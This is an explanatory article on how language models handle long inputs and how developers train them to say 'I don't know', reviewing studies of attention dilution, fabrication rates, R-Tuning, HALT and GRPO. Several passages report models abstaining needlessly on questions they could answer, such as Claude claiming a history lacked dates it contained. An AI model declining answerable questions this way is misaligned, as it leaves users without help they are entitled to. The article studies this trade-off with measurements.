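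Nearly all large language models use an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents what kind of information the token has, and the value carries the information itself. To write the next token, the model compares the latest query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. Many units called heads do this in parallel, and the process repeats over dozens of layers.

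Attention does not track word order on its own, so most models add a position encoding. One common method rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens has had no training on the angles for larger distances and tends to fail on longer inputs. Developers can fix this by squeezing the positions together. LongChat-13B's developers extended its window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens by fitting eight positions into the space of one, then trained the model further on texts of the new length.

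Training on long texts takes a lot of computation, so developers often do it only late in training. MPT-30B was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens, then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192.

The amount of computation attention requires was a bigger obstacle. If a model compares every token with every earlier one, the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens is 250 times as long as one of 4,000 but has about 62,500 times as many pairs of tokens to compare. The model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, whose memory use grows in proportion to the length.

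DeepSeek (2026) reduced both computation and memory use in its V4 models by compressing the cache. Some layers attend only to a selection of the compressed entries, while others compress the text much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

Other developers replace most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three such layers for every layer of full attention. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored in the summary under that token's key and adds the difference between the new value and the stored one. Older information can fade. A fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a million tokens, so the remaining full-attention layers still matter.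 Kimi K3, a Chinese model with a million-token window, has a similar mix and needs no position encoding, because the fading reflects the order of the tokens.

Using the whole window is still expensive. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens, so a full window costs about $10 before any output. At the same price, the input for the web search about Claude Shannon would cost six cents. Some systems, including DeepSeek's, can store the keys and values of a long document and reuse them for later questions instead of processing the document again.

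### Reading everything or selecting passages

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 400 search queries. Each system had to identify the document that answered each query. One was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with the whole collection in its input. The other was a small dense retriever, which matches lists of numbers as the system of Lewis and colleagues did.

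With 500 documents, or about 45,000 tokens, Gemini identified the right one for 95.0% of queries and the retriever for 95.5%. With 10,000 documents, close to a million tokens, the figures fell to 16.2% and 20.2%. Reading everything was no more accurate than retrieval, but the researchers had trained only the retriever for this kind of task. To read everything, the model has to store the collection as keys and values, which Gollapudi and colleagues estimate takes about a thousand times as much memory as the retriever's index.

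Length explains only part of the decline. For each query, the full collection also included about 24 documents chosen because they resembled a right answer, and the smaller collections contained few of these. The retriever scores each document separately, so the length of the input can't affect its scores, yet its accuracy fell almost as far as Gemini's. The test was also harsh on retrieval because it counted only the top result, while a real system would usually pass several passages to the model.

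Reading the text can work better than retrieval when the retriever's list of numbers misses the detail that matters. On a collection of 10,000 short biographies, a small language model adapted to long inputs found a correct biography for 13.5% of queries, compared with 2.9% for the retriever, though both rates would be too low for practical use.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measures how much better models do when they receive only the relevant text. Models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, using either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with only the relevant parts. People had labeled those parts, so models would gain less from a real retrieval system, which would miss some of them. Chroma sells retrieval software and so has an interest in this result,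 but it published the code for others to check.

The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they abstained when given the full history. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

### How attention gets diluted

To turn matches into weights, an attention head uses a function called softmax. If *s*ᵢ is the score for how well token *i* matches the current query, the token's weight is

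exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

An attention head's weights across all the tokens it can attend to always add up to 1, so each additional token takes a share of the weight. Nakanishi (2025) points out in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* that this flattens attention as the context grows.

Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points above each of *n* irrelevant ones. Its weight is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n*)

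If the relevant token scores 10 higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens, it gets about 69% of the attention weight when *n* is 10,000, 18% when *n* is 100,000 and 2% when *n* is 1,000,000. To keep 69% at 1,000,000, it would need a lead of 14.6. A distracting token that scores as high as the relevant one takes as much weight as 22,000 irrelevant tokens.

Gollapudi and colleagues measured this dilution in a small model they had trained to identify documents. In one of the layers where the model settles on its answer, they divided the size of the right document's contribution by the size of the layer's total attention output. The table shows this ratio and the accuracy of both the model and the dense retriever.

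| Documents in the collection | Right document's contribution, relative to the total | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The researchers then restricted the later layers to the 256 documents that had scored highest at an earlier layer. With 10,000 documents, the model's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 18.8%, almost level with the retriever's. This is good evidence that dilution caused most of the gap between the model and the retriever, though not the decline in both. The model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, so a model trained on long inputs would probably score higher than 0.2% with 10,000.

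The one-head example simplifies several things. Irrelevant tokens have different scores, and position affects scores too. A model also has many heads, and it may be able to use a fact even if only a few of them find it. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the same layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, although the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%.

The example also leaves out attention sinks. An attention head with nothing useful to attend to must still distribute all its weight, and most models learn to put much of it on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model that put 46.7% of its attention there. Adding a gate that lets a head output nothing cut the figure to 4.8%. But in the paper's own tests on tiny models, the size of the sink and the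 effect of a fact's position varied independently, so removing the sink may not help a model use the middle of a text.

Developers can also change the weights directly. Nakanishi multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the context length, so that the relevant token's lead grows along with the number of competitors. With a scaling constant *c* and an original lead of Δ, the weight becomes

1 / (1 + *n*^(1 − *c*Δ))

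and no longer falls with length as long as *c*Δ is at least 1. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single rule of this kind can't suit all heads, because they need different amounts of scaling. Vasylenko and Pitorro (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

Training can also help. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports a method that raised the share of attention going to the content of the context from 13.5% to 41.4%. For all these reasons, the figure for a particular model may differ from the 2% in the example, but the example shows why a model needs either a larger lead or fewer competitors as its input grows.

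### Facts in the middle of a text

Liu and colleagues gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position in the list. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last, and lower when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference could exceed 20 percentage points. In the worst cases, the model scored lower with the right document in its input than with no documents, when it scored 56.1%.

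A larger window did not solve this. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens performed almost identically on inputs that fit into both. Retrieving 50 passages instead of 20 also helped little, improving accuracy by about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3.

The pattern has changed in later models. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did worse with facts at the very start than with those in the middle. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the problem partly to training that gives models too little reason to use every part of a text. Training a model on questions whose answers depended on short segments, about 128 tokens each, within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced the loss of accuracy in the middle.

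By 2025, a fact's position in a long text made no notable difference to models' performance in a Chroma test of 11 positions. The test was easy, though, and some models still did worse at certain positions on harder tasks.

### Length and near misses

Some of the decline occurs even when nothing else in the input could be mistaken for the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. When unrelated essays extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on these problems was 24 points lower than without the essays.

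The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on school mathematics, and from 97% to 47% on the simpler task of adding three numbers from a list. The masked filler changed only the distance between the information and the question. It couldn't have diluted the model's attention, because masked tokens receive no weight. Du and colleagues connect the drop to biases that models acquire in training, where related pieces of text are probably rarely so far apart.

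Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics problems and lost 4 on the multiple-choice problems.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers from the copy alone in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of another small model, Mistral-7B, from 36% to 67% on the mathematics problems. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on an established test of long inputs. The method fails if the model leaves a necessary passage out of the copy.

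Real documents contain irrelevant text, and also sentences that look like the answer to a question but aren't. In its main experiments, Chroma inserted one sentence into texts of different lengths and asked 18 models about it. In one case, the models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Chroma then added misleading sentences, such as one about a college professor's advice to write every day. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question was less similar to the sentence containing the answer.

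When such sentences were present, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. A long text can therefore increase either false answers or needless abstentions, depending on how the developer trained the model. Long conversations also fill the window, and in them models repeat some of their own earlier mistakes.

All 18 models Chroma tested did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays or papers, a result that remains unexplained.

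### Questions that the documents don't answer

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures how often models invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. Roig, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it. The correct answer to every question was known in advance, so no language model had to judge the answers. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered instead of saying that the information was missing.

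The study tested 35 openly available models and used 172 billion tokens. All 35 were tested on collections of 32,000 tokens, 26 also on 128,000, and 11 on 200,000. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate for each of seven models at any setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
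| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions even at 32,000 tokens. Nineteen of the 26 models fabricated more often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, and all 11 models tested at 200,000 did so more often there than at 32,000. The increase varied widely. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only three percentage points, while GLM 4.6 went from being one of the better models to inventing answers to most of the questions.

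Roig emphasizes that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but this is partly because the best models at shorter lengths, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at that length. The increase within each model is therefore better evidence of the effect of length than the change in the lowest rate.

How well a model finds facts in a document is a poor predictor of how often it will invent them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both correctly extracted about 90% of the facts that were in the documents. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the questions about missing information, while Llama fabricated answers to 50%. The two models would get similar scores on a test that covered only facts in the text.

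Accuracy fell most with length on questions that required combining several documents. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly, but its accuracy on multi-document questions had fallen to 61%, from 93% at 32,000 tokens. A long window should be most useful for multi-document questions, since no single passage contains the answer.

Roig also tested the common advice to use a temperature of zero for factual work. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. A higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate in 53% of the combinations tested, though often only slightly. At zero, some models were also more likely to get stuck repeating themselves in long contexts. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.6% of responses at zero temperature and 0.05% at the highest temperature.

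The documents were in English and followed templates, so real contracts or reports could give different rates. The study also didn't include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models.

### Telling a model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested whether telling models not to make up answers stops them from doing so. They inserted invented facts about the characters into text from Honoré de Balzac's series of novels, *La Comédie humaine*, then asked four models about those facts and about things the text didn't mention. In half of the tests, they told the models to reply that the information was not mentioned if the text neither stated nor implied it, and ended the instruction with "Don't make it up."

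The table shows the results with each model's window full. In each pair, the first figure is without the added instruction and the second is with it. Each figure appears to be based on about 100 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Window in tokens | Stated facts answered correctly | Answers invented when the text had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 27% → 10% |
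| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 14% → 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 16% → 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 22% → 23% |

The instruction had a clear effect only on GPT-5 mini. It cut invented answers by 17 points, but correct answers about stated facts also fell by 17 points, because the model often replied that the text didn't mention them. If right and wrong answers carry equal weight, the instruction helps only when more than half of the questions have no answer in the text. When most questions do have one, as people asking about a document usually expect, the instruction would do more harm than good with this model. It did much less harm in shorter texts. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5 mini's correct answers fell only from 96% to 90%, while its invented answers fell from 26% to 10%.

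In a second test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a full window in nine different patterns. They conclude that models fail when facts are dispersed, but GPT-5 mini's results suggest otherwise. Without the added instruction, it found all ten facts when they were spread evenly, but none in one of the two patterns that clustered them around the middle and six in the other. That looks more like the old weakness with facts in the middle of a text. Claude 4.5 Haiku's results fit the paper's conclusion better, since it found only three of the evenly spread facts. The test used only one set of ten questions for each pattern, which is enough to reveal a severe failure but not to establish its cause.

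### How far the problem has shrunk

The best models can now find a single, clearly stated fact almost anywhere in a long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025, could already find such a fact in a million tokens of Balzac 99% of the time.

Models still do worse on tasks with many steps as the input gets longer, but newer models' scores drop less. One test, GraphWalks, fills the input with a network of links between random codes. In its harder version, the model must follow these links outward from a starting point. Agentpedia, an unofficial site about AI models, lists scores from June 2026 for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 out of 100 with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 68.1 with a million, a drop of about 18 points. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, scored 91.1 and 79.4, a drop of about 12.

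Part of the remaining loss comes from the task itself, because a longer input contains a larger network to search. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with a million tokens on an easier version that asks only for the codes that link directly to a given code.

Models still have difficulty telling similar documents apart, as Gemini 3 Flash's 16.2% in the July 2026 study shows. GraphWalks also doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer that isn't in the text. Roig's figures do, but they stop at 200,000 tokens and come from models available at the end of 2025, so they may overstate the problem in current models. For a contract or a manual, which takes up only a small part of a million-token window, the results at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens are more relevant.

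## Teaching abstention by example

When GPT-5 mini's context window was full, telling it not to make things up lowered its rate of correct answers by as much as its rate of invented ones. Developers can instead teach a model when to abstain by training it on examples that pair the questions it usually gets right with answers, and other questions with "I don't know". This can work only if the model's internal activity already differs between the two kinds of question.

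### Signals of knowing

Researchers at Anthropic found evidence of such a difference in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The estimates were informative, and they improved when the models could see several of their own answers first. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

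In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal of whether the model knows a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Across all four subjects, some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

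These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist, though this reduced refusals only slightly across all 100 questions. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had found the features in the version of Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained, so chat training probably linked an existing signal to declining.

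Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because a group of features that push it to say it lacks information is active for any question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses these features. The unknown name Michael Batkin leaves them active, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features by hand, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

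The same failure can happen without any intervention when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The name may still suppress the default, and the model then gives a plausible guess. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that other people had written, though it declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher. This may also be why models in HalluHard guessed more about obscure real items than about invented ones. The signal seems to track whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can recall the particular fact. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

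### The sampling recipe

To connect the signal to the right behaviour, developers first need to find out which questions the model can answer. The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
3. Compare each sampled answer with the reference answer.
4. If the share of right answers reaches a chosen threshold, keep a right answer as the training example. Otherwise, write "I don't know".
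5. Fine-tune the model on these examples, which means continuing its training on them.

The table shows two questions with ten samples each. The counts are invented, but the second question and its wrong answers come from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Right | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
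| Who was the first president of the United States? | George Washington (9), John Adams (1) | 9 | "George Washington" |
| Where is Benedict located? (Reference answer: Hubbard County) | Texas (3), Louisiana (3), New Mexico (2), Washington (2) | 0 | "I don't know" |

Any sensible threshold gives the same labels for these two questions. The choice of threshold matters when a model answers a question correctly only some of the time. Asked "What is the capital of Toledo District?", the model that Gekhman and colleagues studied sometimes gave the right answer (Punta Gorda) and sometimes a wrong one (Belmopan). If three of ten samples are right, a threshold of 0.1 keeps the answer and a threshold of 0.5 replaces it with "I don't know".

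As in scoring, the right threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.5 suits a penalty of one point. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used 0.1 in their basic version, which suits a penalty of a ninth of a point. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a training set with a threshold of 1.0, where a single wrong sample is enough to make "I don't know" the target response.

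Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model is right. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten samples will be correct, which is enough to meet a threshold of 0.1.

### Why the labels must fit the model

Models differ in what they know, so training every model on the same true answers, or reusing another model's list of unknown questions, can teach the wrong habit.

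Gekhman and colleagues tested how fine-tuning a model on correct answers it couldn't already give affects its accuracy. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions about people, places and organizations, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it made more mistakes on other questions.

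The harm extended to facts that the model had reliably recalled before. When every training example was a fact new to the model, its accuracy on the test questions it had originally answered most reliably was 96% with early stopping and 56% after 50 passes through the training data. Training on one kind of question, such as where a place is, also increased errors on unrelated kinds, such as who founded a company.

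The researchers then took a set in which half of the examples were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The shares in this table are calculated from their figures for the questions on which the model did not abstain.

| Label for the unknown half | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
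| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

With early stopping, the new labels cut the error rate by 35 percentage points but also lowered accuracy by 7 points. They also prevented most of the damage from long training. The experiment used one model and short questions, so the effects may differ in size for current assistants. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the same principle to its Llama 3 models by keeping fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

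Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can learn what kind of answer such questions usually have, and it then gives that kind of answer to new unfamiliar questions. They demonstrated this with multiple-choice questions and a small model, Llama 2 7B. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. After training, the model split its predictions between B and C on new unfamiliar questions but still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones.

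By the same logic, a model whose unfamiliar training examples all have specific, confident answers learns to answer other unfamiliar questions that way. If those examples are answered "I don't know", it learns to abstain. Kang and colleagues confirmed this on trivia questions. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on just as many "I don't know" replies, but assigned them to questions regardless of familiarity. That copy also learned to abstain, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Labels taken from a different model would also partly fail to match which questions are unfamiliar to the model being trained.

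A second cause may be that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, an effect reported in research cited by *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). A model that has just learned that one obscure village is in Hubbard County might then place other villages there.

### Whole answers: R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty

Two methods from 2023 apply these ideas to short questions. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. In the main version, each training example contains the true answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This still trains the model to state facts it got wrong when asked, although with a warning attached.

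A variant of R-Tuning samples ten answers and measures how much they disagree, using the entropy

*u* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the share of samples that give answer *j*. If all ten agree, *u* is 0. In the table of sampled answers above, it is 0.33 for the question about the first president and 1.37 for the one about Benedict. The more uncertain half of the questions get "I am unsure". This sorts questions without checking any answers, and it generally worked slightly better than a single graded attempt. However, it treats a mistake that the model makes every time as knowledge.

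Yang and colleagues took 8,000 trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each from Llama 2 Chat 13B, and compared several ways of labelling them. One method uses all ten samples but replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question with nine right samples appears nine times with its answer and once with "I don't know", so the training data reflects how often the model answers each question correctly.

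The table shows results on other questions from the same trivia collection. The abstention column covers questions that neither the original model nor the new version answered correctly. Needless abstention is how often the new version abstained on questions the original model got right.

| Method | Abstained when neither was right | Needless abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 74% |
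| Instruction that allows abstaining, no training | 34% | 13% | 65% |
| Training, threshold of 0.1 | 48% | 10% | 71% |
| Training on all ten samples | 68% | 16% | 69% |

Training with the 0.1 threshold beat the instruction on all three measures. Training on all ten samples produced many more useful abstentions, but also more needless ones. It left the model about as helpful as before on other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing, according to ratings by two language models.

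### Partial answers: HALT

When an answer is long, a model that abstains on the whole question can withhold much that it would have got right. It may be able to give a saint's date of death but not the place of birth, or solve only the first half of a mathematics problem. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train a model to give the parts it can get right and leave out the rest.

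The method splits the pretrained model's own responses into fragments, such as single facts, reasoning steps or lines of code. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a reference answer or a Wikipedia article. In biographies, where one fact doesn't depend on another, the method deletes the wrong fragments. In mathematics, medicine and code, it replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here".

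In one of their examples, the question is what fraction of a rectangle is covered by a triangle with the same base and height. The most cautious version of the training response gives the triangle's area, 20 square units, and then stops with "Unsure from here". A less cautious version also gives the rectangle's area, 40 square units, before stopping. The least cautious version also gives the answer, one half.

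How cautious the trained model becomes depends on which response the researchers start from. They sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by the share of correct fragments. They cut more from a weaker response, which makes the trained model more cautious. They left out the two weakest responses because training on those could produce a model that said almost nothing correct.

The most cautious model in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, a version of Llama 3 70B trained on all four fields, raised correctness from 51% to 87%. Correctness is the share of the fragments given that are right. Completeness, the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, averaged only 25%. The paper elsewhere describes this as 53% of the completeness that standard fine-tuning achieves, which implies that the standard model reached about 47%.

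Based on these averages, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the standard model gives roughly 47 right and 45 wrong, while the cautious HALT model gives roughly 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT removes about 41 errors but loses about 22 correct statements, so it is the better choice if a false statement does more than about half as much harm as a true one does good. The error counts may overstate the benefit, because in three of the four fields every step after the first mistake counts as wrong.

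Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared methods by F1, which combines correctness and completeness in one score. These are their results for Llama 3 70B trained on each field separately:

| Method | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Abstaining on whole questions | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Cutting the ends off answers at random | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
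| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Partial answers did better than all-or-nothing abstention in every field, and by a wide margin in code, where abstaining on the whole question discards many correct lines. HALT was clearly better than standard fine-tuning only in biographies. In medicine, cutting parts at random did just as well, so the scores there are not evidence that HALT omits the right parts. HALT's main advantage with this model is that developers can choose how cautious it should be, although each level of caution requires training a separate model.

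The researchers also tried labelling doubtful parts "Uncertain" instead of leaving them out. Completeness then stayed close to that of standard fine-tuning, and the unlabelled parts were about as reliable as HALT's normal output. This suits a programmer who would rather fix a doubtful line than receive an incomplete program. They didn't try it on biographies, because a model could add any number of uncertain statements about a person.

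HALT adds no computation when the trained model answers a question. Fine-tuning the smaller models took five or six hours on one graphics processor, and the 70-billion-parameter model took three or four hours on eight, not counting sampling and checking responses.

### Whether the habit transfers

Yang and colleagues found that a model trained to abstain on trivia largely does the same on subjects not covered in that training. Their version trained on all ten samples abstained on 86% of 1,000 questions about scientific papers published after its pretraining, compared with 29% for the original model with an instruction that allowed abstaining. The trained version also abstained on 9% of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly.

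On a set of real search questions, however, needless abstention rose to 24%, from 16% on trivia, and accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. The model could still distinguish questions it was likely to get right from those it wasn't, but its threshold for abstaining was less well placed. The 2022 Anthropic paper reported a similar problem on new tasks, where the model's predictions were useful but poorly calibrated.

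Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, but their evidence is mixed. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured how well this ranking placed correct answers above wrong ones. On subjects outside the training set, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lost in two. Its advantage was largest in the biggest model, LLaMA 13B.

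Models trained with R-Tuning also declined at least 87% of questions that have no valid answer, such as those about made-up concepts, compared with at most 35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. Those tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. HALT's published tests cover only the four fields its models were trained on, so they don't show whether the training works in other fields, such as law.

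### A phrase or a judgement

A model could also learn to say "I don't know" as a stock phrase, without connecting it to what it can recall. In the control experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model abstained selectively when the labels matched its familiarity with the material, but learned only how often to use the phrase when they didn't.

Selective abstention can still depend on how a question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed not to know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question it did the reverse, admitting ignorance when asked directly and inventing a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. A training method called ESMA made the model's responses consistent in both cases. Two examples can't show how common the problem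 is, but they show that what a model says it knows can differ from what it can answer. Developers should therefore test abstention with several wordings of each question.

Evidence from inside the models points to a real but crude judgement. In Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiarity of a name affects whether the model declines to answer, so declining depends partly on what the model has learned. But checking whether Karpathy's name is familiar won't separate the facts about him that the model has stored from those it hasn't.

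### How labels age

Each label records what one version of a model could answer when it was sampled. If developers later train the model on new documents, it may learn the answers to questions that its examples taught it to decline. The newsletter article *Does teaching a LLM to say "No" help with hallucinations?* warns that such a model may keep refusing, but offers no measurements. Later training can also weaken old knowledge, as it did for PaLM 2-S, and the model would then be guessing on some questions it could once answer reliably.

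A change in how the model answers can also make labels outdated. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall some stored facts only after writing out their reasoning. If developers sample short, immediate answers, they will label many of those facts "I don't know", and the model may then abstain on questions it could have answered after a few lines of reasoning. Developers should sample the model the way people will use it.

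Developers can also leave the sampling until late in post-training and repeat it after each major update. Sampling ten answers to each of the 8,000 questions in *Alignment for Honesty* produces 80,000 short responses, a small job for a company that trains large models. Long answers take more work to relabel because a person or another model has to check every fragment.

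## Teaching abstention by reward

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated labels by using answers the model gives during training, which reflect what it can answer at that moment. A grader scores each answer, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on how the score for "I don't know" compares with the score for a wrong answer.

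### How GRPO compares answers

Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It is popular because it is stable and, as Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, needs no second large model to estimate how good an average answer would be. Each training step has five parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
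2. A grader gives each answer a reward. For factual questions, this is usually another language model that compares the answer with a reference.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit per step.
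5. A penalty called the KL term holds the model near its starting point, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities.

Suppose a model answers a question four times. One answer is right, two are wrong, and one is "I don't know". The table compares two ways of rewarding these answers. The first gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The second gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

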